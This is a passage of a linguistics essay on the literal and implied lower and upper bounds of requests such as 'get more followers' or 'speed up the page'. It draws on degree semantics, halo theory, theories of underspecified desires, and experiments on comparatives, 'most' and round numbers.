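In the 1999 analysis, the end of a scale matters only through an implicature. Kennedy and Levin's *Measure of Change* (2008) instead makes the end part of the scale that the verb uses. They propose that verbs of change contain a function measuring how much a thing changes over an event. Schindler (2024) gives their two-step definition in *On the semantic structure of deadjectival verbs*.

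First, take a measure function m and cut off its scale at some degree d. The new function, m↑d, gives the same results as m above d, and gives d for anything at or below it. Second, put the cut at the degree the thing has when the event starts:

m∆(x)(e) = m↑d(x)(end of e), where d = m(x)(start of e).

In these two lines, d is the starting degree, not the difference. For the account, m counts followers and the cut is at 1,240. If the month ends with 1,500 followers, the function returns 1,500 on a scale whose bottom is 1,240, a change of 260. If it ends with 1,200, the function returns 1,240, the bottom of the scale, so the account hasn't grown.

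Kennedy and Levin analyse comparatives in almost the same way. "Taller than Nick" uses the height scale with everything below Nick's height cut off. This explains why the same expressions of amount work with both verbs of change and comparatives. People can warm soup 10 degrees or call it 10 degrees warmer, and they can warm it too much or call it too much warmer than someone else's.

The verb still needs a standard that the change must meet. Kennedy's principle of Interpretive Economy, which favours the end points of a scale over degrees that depend on context, limits the choice:

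- The bottom of the shortened scale is always available, because every change starts somewhere. With this standard, any change at all is enough, and there is no finish.
- The top is available only if the adjective's scale has one, as with "dry" and "empty". With this standard, the thing has to go all the way.

Changing completely entails changing at least a little, so the second reading, on which the change is complete, is stronger, and listeners prefer it when it is available. Kennedy finds "The shirt dried, but it didn't become dry" possible but awkward, because the listener first assumes that the shirt is dry and then has to revise that assumption. Adding a phrase such as "for 15 seconds" removes the awkwardness. For example, a sink can empty for 15 seconds and still have water in it when someone closes the drain.

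Choosing a verb instead of a comparative can therefore greatly change a request's literal meaning. Correcting one of a dataset's 400 errors makes the data cleaner, but "clean the data" normally means correcting all 400.

### Whether the finish is the end of the scale

Kennedy and Levin's two standards leave a large gap between the smallest possible change and the largest. Kennedy and Levin allow one exception, which is that a verb's meaning can come to include a particular degree by convention. They think "cool", for example, includes room temperature when people talk about soup. But much of what people ask for is still between the smallest change and the largest.

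Kearns had already argued, against the 1999 analysis, that the finish is the threshold of the adjective. On this view a thing that has finished darkening is dark, and doesn't have to be as dark as possible. The evidence comes from pairs of sentences:

- "The sky darkened in an hour, but it wasn't completely dark" is fine.
- "The sky darkened in an hour, but it wasn't dark" is a contradiction, if the darkening took the whole hour.

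Kearns finds the same pattern when a room quietens or fruit ripens. With "dry" and "empty", the adjective's threshold is the top of the scale, so the two theories give the same result. They differ on instructions such as "quieten the office". Quietness has a maximum, so on Kennedy and Levin's analysis the preferred reading is that the office must become silent, while on Kearns's it only has to become quiet for an office.

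The threshold can also depend on what people want. In one of Kearns's examples, the soup cooled in ten minutes, "so we had to reheat it". In another, it cooled in ten minutes, so they started eating. "Cool" means too cool to eat in the first example and cool enough to eat in the second. These are different temperatures, and neither is the bottom of any temperature scale.

Even if reaching an adjective's threshold can provide a finish, becoming wide is not the finish for "widen". "The gap widened in ten minutes, but it was still narrow" is coherent. Kearns connects this with the fact that people rarely call a gap "almost wide" or "only just wide" unless they mean wide enough for something. The threshold of "wide" seems too indistinct to pick out. "Fast" is similar, since an "almost fast" page sounds strange, and a page can speed up all afternoon and still be slow. So even on Kearns's theory,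 a programmer who hears "speed up the page" doesn't learn that the page must end up fast.

Kennedy and Levin replied that the sky example is about how much of the sky went dark. They argue that it sounds wrong to say "All of the sky darkened in an hour" and then add that it wasn't completely dark. McNally (2017), in *On the scalar properties and telicity of degree achievements*, answers that the sentence is fine if it concerns how dark the sky became, not how much of it darkened. Schindler sides with Kennedy and Levin about the sky, but is somewhat hesitant about the sentence meant to settle the matter. These judgements are probably too delicate to decide between the theories.

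McNally's other examples are harder to dismiss. Someone can finish sharpening a pencil even though no pencil is ever maximally sharp. A winemaking guide tells readers to add sugar or grape juice concentrate until the wine is to their taste, and then refers to the point when they have "finished sweetening it". Gelatin can finish hardening without becoming as hard as possible, and fruit has finished drying when it is leathery. It seems unlikely that the English verb "sweeten" specifies a conventional degree of sweetness, particularly when the instructions leave the degree to the winemaker.

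McNally concludes that a finish requires only a standard that people can identify in the situation. End points make good standards because they are easy to identify. The standards for "wide" and "fast" are usually harder to identify because people apply these words by comparing a thing with others of its kind, which leaves the boundary unclear.

Schindler sees no need for a new theory, because listeners could infer the standard from context each time. But accepting this means accepting much of what McNally wanted. If context can supply a stopping point whenever people know what the change is for, the shape of the adjective's scale no longer determines whether there is one and only affects how much help the listener needs.

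Schindler is more persuasive about soup, an example that linguists have discussed since the 1960s and that may have distorted their picture of "cool". Cooking is unusual in having well-known target temperatures. A planet can cool to a temperature that allows life, and the air can cool to 25°C after rain, without anyone expecting either to reach a particular temperature. An instruction to "cool the server room" has an endpoint if the equipment has a known safe temperature, but otherwise it has no set endpoint, as with the planet.

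Schindler also distinguishes whether a change has an endpoint from whether the thing ends up with the property that the adjective names, which linguists often treat as one question. For example, one stain is enough to make a clean shirt dirty, so someone who has dirtied a shirt has made it dirty. But dirt has no maximum, so a child in a muddy field can go on dirtying the same shirt all day.

McNally's account is the most useful one for "speed up the page". If the shopkeeper and the programmer both know that the page should load in 500 milliseconds, the programmer can sensibly report having finished speeding it up. If neither has a figure in mind, they may wonder what "finished" means.

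### "More" as the name of a difference

The usual analysis of "taller" treats "-er" as the greater-than relation between two degrees. Zhang and Ling, in *Comparatives Revisited*, propose that "-er" and "more" stand for the difference between the degrees. They begin with sentences such as "He drank till he blacked out. Then he drank a bit more." Here "more" is additive and stands for the amount added. Li derived this additive use from the comparative one, while Zhang and Ling derive the comparative use from it.

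On their theory a comparative is a subtraction. The position of the thing being compared, minus the position of the baseline, equals the differential. They write all three as intervals, or ranges of degrees, and "-er" by itself is the interval

(0, +∞),

which contains every amount above zero and has no upper limit. A more specific phrase narrows it. "At most 4 inches taller" leaves the amounts above zero up to 4 inches, and "between 2 and 4 inches taller" leaves those from 2 to 4.

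Intervals are useful when the baseline is a range. Suppose the account has two rivals, with 3,000 and 3,100 followers, and the owner wants between 200 and 400 more than each. The account needs at least 3,300 followers to be 200 ahead of the larger rival. It can have at most 3,400 to be no more than 400 ahead of the smaller, so the target is 3,300 to 3,400. If the owner asked for exactly 200 more than each, no number would work, because the rivals have different follower counts.

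Positions and differences also belong on separate scales. "10 o'clock" is a position in time and "one hour" is a distance between positions, so a person can arrive "one hour earlier" than 11 o'clock but not "10 o'clock earlier". The scale of differences has a meaningful zero (no difference) even when the scale of positions doesn't.

Zhang and Zhang develop the idea by comparing "-er" with "another". "Another apple" makes sense only if someone has already mentioned or noticed an apple, and "taller" likewise needs a height to start from. They also note that Mandarin uses the same word, *gāo*, for both "tall" and "taller", without anything like "-er". This suggests that the adjective itself expresses the comparison and that English "-er" has some other function.

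The Mandarin evidence does not settle what that role is, since languages may assign parts of the meaning to different words. The choice of theory also makes no difference to what would literally satisfy a bare request. The advantage of Zhang and Ling's version is that it includes the amount in the meaning even when nobody mentions it, which makes it easy to see how other words affect that amount.

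### "Slightly" and "significantly"

Adverbs such as "slightly" and "significantly" restrict the amount without giving a number. Zhang and Zhang analyse "much taller" by raising the bottom of the interval: the difference must reach a threshold for counting as large. "Significantly" works in much the same way. If t is the smallest improvement that would count as significant, and s the largest that would count as slight, the requests allow these amounts:

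- **faster:** (0, +∞)
- **significantly faster:** [t, +∞)
- **slightly faster:** (0, s]

"Significantly" sets a minimum, because a change must reach a certain size to be significant. "Slightly" sets no minimum above zero, because even the smallest change is slight. *Telicity Corresponds to Degree of Change* classes "slightly" with "partially" and "somewhat" as a minimizing adverb, one that keeps the change from going past some point.

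Kenny's test reflects this. If people are straightening a rope slightly, they have already straightened it slightly. But suppose a programmer is working through a list of fixes that will cut a page's load time from 800 milliseconds to 400. After the first fix, the page loads in 790 milliseconds. It has sped up slightly, but nobody would yet say that it has sped up significantly.

"Speed up the page significantly" sets a minimum improvement but no point at which the programmer should stop. If t is 200 milliseconds, the programmer has satisfied the instruction once the page loads in 600 milliseconds, and cutting another 100 also satisfies it. If the instruction is instead to speed up the page "by 200 milliseconds", read as an exact amount, the programmer should stop at 600.

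The threshold t also depends on context, much as the threshold for "fast" does, but it applies to changes. Cutting 200 milliseconds is a large improvement for a page that takes 800 milliseconds to load, but a trivial one for a report that takes an hour to compile. So "significantly" rules out the trivial changes that a bare "faster" allows, but the programmer still has to work out which changes are trivial.

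"They straightened the rope slightly for ten minutes" sounds odd, which the lecture notes describe as a problem for the analysis. Since "slightly" doesn't give the change an endpoint, it should combine with "for ten minutes", just as "cooled" combines with "for an hour" in "The metal cooled for an hour". The upper limit that "slightly" puts on the change may explain the oddness, because several slight changes in a row can add up to a change that isn't slight, whereas two hours of cooling in a row are still cooling.

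The same thing can happen with a standing instruction. A manager who tells an assistant every Monday to "raise the price slightly" may be content with 1 per cent each time, but after 70 weeks the price will have doubled.

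## Why a tiny increase does not satisfy the request

If the account has 1,241 followers after the intern's first month, it has more followers than before, but the owner still has good reason to complain. The lower bound of the request is the smallest change that would count as doing what the owner asked. Taken literally, the request has a lower bound of one additional follower, but the owner's lower bound is clearly higher, perhaps 50 or 100, although the owner never mentioned one.

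A simple explanation would be that "more" just means "noticeably more". The evidence is against it.

### "Longer than" and "long compared to"

English speakers can compare two things explicitly or implicitly, in Kennedy's terms. In an explicit comparison, they use a form such as "longer than", whose conventional meaning is that one degree exceeds another. In an implicit comparison, they use the plain adjective and adjust the context, as in "Compared to that essay, this one is long".

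"This essay is longer than that one" and "Compared to that essay, this one is long" both work for comparing a 600-word essay with a 200-word one. If the other essay has 597 words, the first sentence is still fine, but the second sounds wrong. Kennedy calls judgements about such slight differences crisp judgements. Similarly, someone very slightly taller than Bill is not tall compared to Bill.

Kennedy's explanation is that "compared to that essay" shrinks the comparison class to the two essays, so "long" must be true of one and false of the other. People won't apply a vague word to one thing and withhold it from another that is almost the same. Anyone who calls the 600-word essay long has to call the 597-word essay long too, so "long" can't distinguish them. "Longer" isn't vague in this way and only requires the two lengths to differ.

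Crisp judgements also help to classify other languages. Kennedy concludes that Japanese has explicit comparison, even though it has no visible equivalent of "-er", because its speakers can use the ordinary comparative for the 600-word and 597-word essays. Kennedy thinks other languages may well have only implicit comparison. One candidate is Samoan, whose speakers say something like "The Queen Mary is big, the Aquitania is small". In a language with only implicit comparison, the literal meaning of a request for more followers could include a lower bound, which the English request lacks.

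### An experiment with lines

Castillo-Gamboa, Wellwood and Rudin (2021), in *Being tall compared to compared to being tall and being taller*, tested the two forms using six sets of 12 thin lines, whose heights rose gently in some sets and steeply in others. Forty participants recruited online looked at pairs of lines that were one, three or five places apart in the same set. Each participant judged only one kind of sentence, either "The blue line is taller than the red line" or "The blue line is tall compared to the red line". The blue line was taller in half of the combinations.

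The researchers counted a response as matching if the participant accepted the sentence when the blue line was taller or rejected it when the red line was taller.

| Places apart | Matching responses, "taller than" | Matching responses, "tall compared to" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 90% |
| 3 | 91% | 92% |
| 5 | 91% | 94% |

Distance did not affect responses to "taller than", as expected if any difference in height makes it true. The remaining 9% of responses look like ordinary mistakes, since they were just as common when the lines were far apart. With "tall compared to", matching responses increased with distance. Participants were also more reluctant to accept this sentence when the blue line was taller (89% matching) than to reject it when the red line was taller (94%).

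These effects are small. Kennedy's example suggests there should be many more refusals for neighbouring lines, though the lines may have differed by more than the essays, whose lengths are within half a per cent of each other. The steepness of the set also had no detectable effect, which is odd because neighbouring lines presumably differ more in a steep set. Participants may have judged each gap against the other gaps in the same set. That would fit the researchers' view that the threshold for "tall compared to" depends on context. In their example, an 80 cm Golden Retriever might count as tall compared to a 78 cm one at a show for the breed, but not among dogs of all breeds.

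The experiment gives firmer support to the claim that people accept "taller" for small differences as readily as for large ones. This claim matters most for the follower request.

Castillo-Gamboa and colleagues propose that "Alice is tall compared to Bob" is true if

height(Alice) − height(Bob) ≥ s,

where s is the smallest difference that stands out in the context. If s is 5 cm, Alice at 160 cm is tall compared to Bob at 150 cm, even if neither of them is tall. Carol at 180 cm isn't tall compared to Dan at 179 cm, even if both are.

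The owner's reaction to 1,241 followers would make perfect sense if the request had a condition like this one:

followers(account, later) − 1,240 ≥ s, where s is much more than 1.

But the owner said "more", which has no s in its meaning, so the condition must come from somewhere else.

### A gain too small to be worth asking for

The owner may have conveyed the condition as an implicature. A month of the intern's time costs money, and one extra follower won't bring in noticeable business. The intern can therefore infer, by Grice's maxim of relation, that the owner wants a gain large enough to be useful.

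The maxim of quantity supports the same conclusion. A cooperative owner who would be content with a single new follower would say so, because that wish is unusual and the intern would otherwise waste weeks of work. Since this owner didn't, the intern can assume that one new follower isn't enough.

The owner can cancel this implicature by adding "Even one more would do", and the intern then has no reason to aim for 50. The owner might say this if a sponsor had promised to pay any account with more than 1,240 followers. The word "even" also fits the explanation, because it marks one follower as fewer than the intern would have expected.

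This account rightly leaves s vague. Nobody can say exactly how many followers make a month's work worthwhile, and the owner would probably hesitate to say whether a gain of 30 was enough.

### A difference too small to count

Another possible explanation relies on granularity. If the owner and the intern think about followers in hundreds, 1,240 and 1,241 count as the same number in their conversation, so the account doesn't have more followers in any sense they care about. The linguist Manfred Krifka has written about the approximate use of number words, and *Pragmatic Halos* (Lasersohn 1999) offers a general theory of imprecise talk.

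In one of Lasersohn's examples, a speaker says that Mary arrived at three o'clock when she actually arrived fifteen seconds after three. Lasersohn regards the statement as false but close enough to the truth. In that conversation, "three o'clock" has a pragmatic halo, a set of times whose differences from three o'clock people can ignore. Adding "exactly" shrinks the halo.

Which exceptions people can ignore depends on what they are doing. "The townspeople are asleep" is usually close enough to true if a few insomniacs are awake at home. It isn't close enough for someone planning to attack the town if the people still awake are the guards. When researchers in a sleep laboratory say "The subjects are asleep", a single waking subject may ruin the experiment.

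Halos explain well how people treat stated targets. Lauer, in *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack*, gives the example of a speaker who says five hundred people attended a rally when 489 did. By the same reasoning, an owner who asks for 1,500 followers will probably be happy with 1,489.

With "more", however, the halo theory predicts that the owner will accept less than the words require, although it was supposed to explain why the owner expects more. Lasersohn forms the halo of a phrase by combining members of the halos of its parts. Suppose the halo of 1,240 runs from 1,230 to 1,250. The halo of "more than 1,240 followers" then runs from "more than 1,230 followers" to "more than 1,250 followers". If a result is close enough whenever it fits any member of the halo, 1,235 followers would be close enough to "more than 1,240", even though the account has lost five.

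Semanticists have met this difficulty with words such as "bent". Any bend at all makes a rod literally bent, but people normally mean something stronger. *Pragmatic halos meet optimality theory* calls this the strengthening problem and proposes that listeners compare the halo of what the speaker said with the halos of the alternatives.

"More" is like "bent" in that any amount above zero literally satisfies it, so a similar repair might work. With the halo from 1,230 to 1,250, an account with 1,241 followers loosely has "the same number" as before. An owner content with the same number had no need to ask for more. The intern can therefore take "more" to mean a number above that halo, which is at least 1,251 followers, a gain of 11.

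If people round anything, it must be the difference between the two totals. Rounding each total to the nearest hundred, instead of using halos, gives the wrong results. Going from 1,240 to 1,250 would count as getting more followers, because the rounded total rises from 1,200 to 1,300, but going from 1,250 to 1,349 would not, because both totals round to 1,300.

The granularity account also passes the cancellation test. On this account, "Even one more would do" is an instruction to count in ones, and once the intern does so, 1,241 is more than 1,240.

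Its weakness is that people often notice a difference and still think it too small. Many owners check their exact number of followers several times a day. Such an owner might notice the new follower within the hour and still say at the end of the month that the intern had failed.

### A wish that the words only partly describe

Both previous accounts add something to what the owner said. Some philosophers would instead start from the owner's desire and argue that "I want more followers" describes it truly but incompletely.

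Fara (2012), in *Specifying Desires*, discusses Fiona, who wants to catch a fish. Catching a poisoned minnow wouldn't satisfy her, because she wants an edible fish big enough for a meal. According to Fara, "Fiona wants to catch a fish" is still true, but it underspecifies her desire. Booth (2023), in *Underspecifying Desires*, similarly argues that what someone truly says they want may be necessary for satisfying their desire without being sufficient. On this view, having more followers is necessary to satisfy the owner, but having 1,241 isn't sufficient.

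Not everyone agrees about Fiona, since one could say that the minnow satisfies her desire to catch a fish but leaves Fiona herself unsatisfied. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) try to settle the matter using the principle that people are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires, rather than intuitions about who got what they wanted.

In the main example, Millie is eating a biscuit and wants to drink milk, but the only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, and she has no inclination to drink it. If any milk would satisfy her desire, she would be disposed to drink the spoiled milk. So her desire must be for something more specific, even though it is true that she wants to drink milk.

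An opponent could reply that Millie is disposed to drink the milk but doesn't want to be sick. People do have such competing desires, as when someone longs for a Porsche but fears going bankrupt. Grant and Phillips-Brown answer with the case of Trina, whose neighbour has put up a full-size plastic replica of Michelangelo's *David*. Trina wants someone to plant a tree that will hide it, but the only trees available that day are bonsais. She has no interest in a bonsai, even though she wouldn't mind if somebody planted one for her, so no competing desire is holding her back.

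The argument applies only partly to followers. A bonsai does nothing to hide a statue, and no amount of spoiled milk adds up to a glass of fresh milk. One follower, however, is a step towards 260, so the owner, unlike Trina with the bonsai, has some inclination towards the tiny gain and would gladly accept it if it were free. The owner still has no inclination to call the job finished at 1,241.

Grant and Phillips-Brown also distinguish incomplete descriptions from loose talk by whether the speaker has to take back what she said when corrected. Brigitte, who lives just outside the city limits of Paris, says at a party in London, "I live in Paris". If someone points out where the limits are, she has to admit that she doesn't live in Paris. But if someone tells Millie, "You don't want milk, you want fresh milk", she has nothing to take back, since she wants both.

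The owner is in Millie's position. If someone says, "You don't want more followers, you want at least a hundred more", the owner can reply that a hundred more is more. So "I want more followers" is literally true, not just close enough to the truth.

The philosopher John Searle makes a more radical claim about incomplete instructions. In a passage quoted in *The limits of expressibility* (Recanati, 2002), he imagines ordering a steak with fried potatoes in a restaurant. The customer takes it for granted, without saying so, that the waiter won't deliver the meal to the customer's house, encase the steak in concrete or stuff it into the customer's pockets. A waiter who serves the steak in concrete still hasn't carried out the order.

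Searle thinks the customer is speaking literally, not hinting at these conditions. Shared background assumptions help determine what counts as obeying the order. The same is true of orders that use "cut". The word has the same meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", but someone who stabs the grass with a knife has disobeyed the first order, and someone who runs a lawnmower over the cake has disobeyed the second.

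The customer couldn't avoid the problem by being more careful, because the list of assumptions is endless and any sentence that spells one out depends on others. An owner who asks for "at least 100 more followers" still assumes that they will be real people, that they won't all leave the next day, and that the intern won't get them by threatening anyone. If Searle is right, the owner may also take for granted that the gain will be worthwhile.

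"Even one more would do" is coherent on both accounts, so the cancellation test can't distinguish them. On Fara's account, it would fill in a detail of the owner's desire that the first sentence left out. On Searle's, it would remove a background assumption.

### A penny more and 0.1 per cent faster

Two other examples distinguish the accounts better. In the first, an employee says "I want more money" and the employer adds a penny a month to their pay. In the second, a shopkeeper asks "Is it faster?" about a web page whose loading time has fallen by 0.1 per cent, from 800 to 799.2 milliseconds.

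| Account | "I want more money" | "Is it faster?" |
|---|---|---|
| Implicature | The penny meets the literal wish but ignores its obvious point | "Yes" is true, but misleading without the figure |
| Granularity | The penny counts only if they are talking in pennies | "No" is close enough to the truth |
| Underspecification | The penny doesn't satisfy the desire | "Yes" is true, since the question reports no desire |

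The granularity account does not explain well why a raise of a penny a month is an insult. Payrolls are accurate to the penny, and an employee negotiating an hourly wage may well be talking in pennies.

The other two accounts differ on whether the employer can truthfully say "You got what you wanted". The employer is being mean but accurate if the minimum is only an implicature, and wrong if the employee wanted something more specific. Most people would probably say the employer is wrong, though philosophers dispute this kind of intuition in Fiona's case.

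Granularity explains the web page example much better. A programmer could naturally answer "No, it's about the same", but if the shopkeeper then showed the measurements, the programmer would have to admit that the page was, strictly speaking, faster. Brigitte had to make a similar admission, so the "no" was loose talk, which halos are meant to explain. The implicature account explains why a plain "yes" would be worse, because the shopkeeper would expect to notice the improvement and might even pay for it. "Yes, by 0.1 per cent" avoids both problems.

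Fara's underspecification account concerns reports of what someone wants, so it doesn't affect the literal answer to a question about speed. Searle could still say that the two people take for granted what sort of difference they are discussing.

The accounts can therefore explain different examples. Halos explain why people can deny that a tiny gain is a gain, while the owner's purpose explains why a gain everyone can see may still be too small. To find the size of s on any of these accounts, the intern has to ask what the owner wants the followers for.

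### "Most" and "more than half"

Linguists have had a similar argument about "most". On the usual analysis, "Most of the shops are open" and "More than half of the shops are open" are true in the same situations. But people tend to use "most" for proportions well above half. Denić and Szymanik, in *Are most and more than half truth-conditionally equivalent?*, cite Solt's finding that writers rarely use it for proportions between 50 and 55 per cent and use it most often for proportions between 80 and 85 per cent. In 2008, 50.7 per cent of Americans were female. "More than half of Americans are female" reports this well, but "Most Americans are female" sounds wrong.

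Solt's explanation is pragmatic. "Most" literally means more than half, but people typically use it when they can easily see that one group is larger than the other, so listeners assume a clear majority. Alternatively, the meaning of "most" may itself include a higher threshold.

Denić and Szymanik used negation to test this. Pragmatic strengthening usually disappears under negation. "John ate a cookie or an apple" suggests that he didn't eat both, but "John didn't eat a cookie or an apple" means that he ate neither, and normally can't be true if he ate both. So if pragmatic strengthening caused the higher threshold of "most", the threshold should fall back to 50 per cent in a negative sentence.

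The researchers used invented words so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about the world. For example, a participant might read that a certain percentage of the birlers are enciad and then judge whether "Most of the birlers are enciad" was true. In a second experiment, the sentences were about what each boy or no boy had done. The analyses included 165 people in the first experiment and 235 in the second, and each person judged only one of the two expressions. The table gives the average percentage at which participants switched between "true" and "false".

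| Sentence | "more than half" | "most" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 48.4 | 51.7 |
| "It is not the case that ..." | 47.3 | 51.0 |
| "Each boy ..." | 48.7 | 55.9 |
| "No boy ..." | 48.6 | 54.8 |

A participant with a threshold of exactly 50 would have scored 49, because the experiments included no percentages between 46 and 52. "More than half" was therefore close to its literal meaning throughout. The threshold for "most" was higher and stayed above half under negation. Denić and Szymanik conclude that the two expressions differ in literal meaning and that the threshold for "most" varies with the context but is at least half.

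The evidence isn't conclusive. In one of the two statistical analyses of the second experiment, negation did affect the gap between the expressions. Participants also varied widely in their thresholds for "most", and some earlier studies that used pictures instead of percentages found no difference in meaning. Still, the results are hard to explain if the higher threshold is only an implicature.

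The figures for "more than half" are more relevant to the follower request because "more than half" is an ordinary comparative. When participants did not know what a birler was or why the number might matter, they accepted any majority. This suggests that a comparative's lower bound is the literal one, and that it rises only when people know what the amount is for.

A threat from the owner shows how the negation test might work for "more": "If we don't get more followers by June, I'll cancel the contract." Suppose the account has 1,241 followers in June. If the lower bound were an ordinary implicature, it should disappear under negation, and the threat would not apply. Many owners would probably cancel anyway and feel justified, which fits better with Searle's background assumptions or with loose talk.

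But if the intern protested that 1,241 is more than 1,240, the owner would have to admit it, whereas someone who denies that 51 per cent is "most" doesn't have to concede so easily. This difference is a good reason to treat the lower bound of "most" as part of the word's meaning and the lower bound of "more" as outside it. It also gives an owner who may end up in a dispute a good reason to write "significantly more", or preferably a number, into the contract.

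## Why "more" does not mean "as much as possible"

If a business owner asks an intern to get more followers, gaining ten million would meet the literal request but alarm the owner. The upper bound of a request is the largest change that the speaker plausibly intends. The literal meaning of "more" doesn't include an upper bound, so the intern must infer it from the owner's choice of words or from what they know about the owner.

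### What the owner could have said

An owner who wanted the maximum could have used the ordinary phrase "get as many followers as possible", but this owner didn't. Listeners infer "not all" from "some" by similar reasoning, so perhaps they can infer "not the maximum" from "more".

The comparison with "some" slightly overstates the case for an implicature. "All" is as short as "some", but "as many followers as possible" is longer than "more followers", so the owner may just have preferred the shorter phrase. Listeners also don't rule out every stronger statement a speaker could have made. Krifka, in *At least some Determiners aren’t Determiners*, gives the example of "Peter ate a fruit", which doesn't suggest that Peter didn't eat an apple, although "Peter ate an apple" is just as short and more informative.

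Still, it is unusual to want as many followers as possible. An intern who pursued that goal would put off other work, spend the whole advertising budget and continue after the account had all the followers it could use. An owner who wanted this would have good reason to say so explicitly, so a request for just "more" gives the intern some evidence that the owner doesn't want the maximum.

Even an owner who says "as many as possible" takes for granted which methods are acceptable, so the phrase means something like "keep going as long as there is an acceptable way to get more", whereas "more" includes no instruction to keep going.

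### "You needn't" and "you mustn't"

Even if the argument works, it supports a weaker conclusion about a request than about a statement. When a student says "I read some of the papers", the lecturer infers that the student didn't read them all. When the lecturer says "Read some of the papers before Monday", the student infers only that they don't have to read them all, so a student who reads every paper hasn't disobeyed.

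Krifka remarks in a footnote that imperatives lead to scalar implicatures similar to those of assertions. On Krifka's account, someone who asserts a sentence claims that it is true and pointedly refrains from claiming the alternatives. By analogy, someone who makes a request asks for one thing and pointedly refrains from asking for the alternatives. But refraining from asking for the maximum isn't the same as asking for less than the maximum. If R stands for "the owner requires", the two possibilities are:

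you need not go further: not R(the maximum)

do not go further: R(not the maximum)

The owner's choice of words supports only the first line, and the second requires an extra assumption. Listeners infer "not all" from "Some athletes smoke" only by assuming that the speaker believes either that all athletes smoke or that not all do. The matching assumption about the request is that the owner either demands the maximum or forbids it. This is usually false, because people neither demand nor forbid most of the things that could happen.

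The same result follows from another phrase the owner could have used, "get more followers, but fewer than you possibly could". If we conclude that the owner doesn't demand the maximum because the owner didn't ask for it, we should also conclude that the owner doesn't demand that the intern fall short of it, because the owner didn't ask for that either. These conclusions are compatible because a request can leave the matter open. They would contradict each other if the owner had instead stated that the intern got more followers, since the intern either got as many as possible or didn't. Fox analyses "John is required to talk to Mary or Sue, or both" the same way in *Too Many Alternatives*. John doesn't have to talk to both of them, but he doesn't have to avoid it either.

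If the owner says "Get more followers. You don't have to get as many as possible," the second sentence sounds like a helpful clarification. "Get more followers, but don't get as many as possible" sounds like a new and rather puzzling instruction, and the intern would want to know what was wrong with the maximum. The ban wouldn't be surprising if "more" already conveyed it.

The word "just" can set a limit or make a request sound small. Thomas (2021) observes that "just take one" means "take one and no more" when few strawberries are left. Said to someone who has politely refused the strawberries, it means "all I'm asking is that you take one", and nobody would mind if that person took five. A listener can tell which meaning is intended by knowing whether the strawberries are scarce. Similarly, "just get a few more followers" might set a limit or try to make the job sound easy.

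A request for "more" lets a person stop short of the maximum, and that permission is still useful. If an owner asks for more followers and an intern spends the year's advertising budget in a month, the intern can't defend the spending by saying that the owner asked for as many followers as possible.

### "More than three children"

The maximum is a remote alternative, and the intern could find a tighter upper bound by considering more modest ones, such as "get more than 1,300 followers". Linguists have studied such statements closely, and for a long time they generally agreed that "more than" conveys no upper bound.

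The standard example is "John has more than three children", which doesn't suggest that John has exactly four. Krifka noticed that "at least" doesn't suggest an exact number either. People can correct "Three boys left" by saying "No, four", but this makes no sense as a reply to "At least three boys left". Krifka's explanation is that "at least" already includes the higher numbers, so the listener has none left to rule out.

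Fox and Martin Hackl explain the missing inference with "more than" by claiming that scales are dense, meaning that there is always another degree between any two. This is natural for weight. Suppose John weighs 160 pounds and someone says that he weighs more than 150. He also weighs more than 159 pounds, more than 159.9, more than 159.99 and so on. A listener can't conclude that all such stronger statements are false, because then John wouldn't weigh more than 150 pounds. Fox and Hackl make the bolder claim that counting works the same way. On their view, grammatical rules don't depend on the fact that nobody has 3.5 children, so "more than 3.5" is among the alternatives to "more than three".

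Their theory also correctly predicts that the inference returns with some requirements. "You're required to read more than 30 books" suggests that you aren't required to exceed any higher number. A rule can set its threshold at exactly 30, even though everyone who satisfies it reads more than 30. But the permission "You're allowed to smoke more than 30 cigarettes" doesn't suggest a limit just above 30.

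Since a request is like a requirement, "get more followers" should suggest that the owner does not require the account to exceed any number above 1,240. As before, this gives permission to stop, but here it would let the intern stop at 1,241, which the owner would consider a failure. The difference is probably that a teacher who says "more than 30" has chosen 30 as the pass mark, whereas 1,240 is just the number of followers the account happened to have.

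Density also can't be the whole explanation. Fox points out that "John has three or more children" shows the same pattern even though the theory doesn't extend to it. Fox therefore suggests more broadly that the inference fails whenever a listener could consistently deny any one of the stronger alternatives but not all of them together.

### Round numbers

Cummins, Sauerland and Solt (2012), in *Granularity and scalar implicature in numerical expressions*, argue that "more than" conveys an upper bound, but that linguists had been looking for it too close to the stated number. If someone born in London says "My birthplace has more than 1,000 inhabitants", this is true but misleading, because it suggests that the place has fewer than a million inhabitants, though not that it has exactly 1,001.

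Their explanation uses granularity, which is how finely a scale is marked. Both 1,000 km and 965 km can be acceptable as the distance from Amsterdam to Vienna, because the first figure is on a scale marked in hundreds of kilometres and the second is on a scale marked in single kilometres. Round numbers such as 100 appear on many scales, including those marked in tens, fifties and hundreds, while a number such as 93 appears only on the finest.

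A speaker who says "more than 1,000" instead of "more than 1,001" may be avoiding an awkward number that would add almost no information. But "more than 80" is no more awkward than "more than 70", so if a speaker says that more than 70 people got married today, a listener can infer that no more than 80 did. In general, "more than n" should suggest "not more than m", where m is a higher number that is at least as round as n. Rounder numbers are further apart, so they should give wider ranges.

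To test this, Cummins and colleagues recruited 1,200 people online, 100 for each version of the task. Each participant read a newspaper's statement that "more than" or "at least" a certain number of people had attended a public meeting about a new highway. The number was 100, 110 or 93. Half the participants estimated a range for the attendance, and the other half gave a single number. The results for "more than" were:

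| Statement | Median top of the range | Most common top of the range | Median single estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 100 | 149 | 150 | 110 |
| more than 110 | 127.5 | 120 | 112 |
| more than 93 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

People who read "more than 100" allowed for a higher attendance than people who read "more than 110", even though 110 is larger. This is hard to explain unless readers considered what else the newspaper could have printed. Of the 60 participants who explained their answers, 25 mentioned a number that the newspaper could have used but didn't. One wrote that, with a higher attendance, "the paper would have said more than 200".

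"At least" showed a similar but weaker pattern, with medians of 125, 125 and 100 for the top of the range. Quite a few participants gave answers that contradicted the statement, including 31 of the 100 who gave a range for "more than 93", but the effect on the top of the range remained without them.

Fox and Hackl had already accepted that an explicit list of options can produce an upper bound. If a form offers the answers "more than 10", "more than 20", "more than 30" and "more than 40", someone who ticks "more than 20" conveys that the number isn't more than 30. The highway experiment suggests that people can supply a list of round numbers themselves.

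### When the number has already come up

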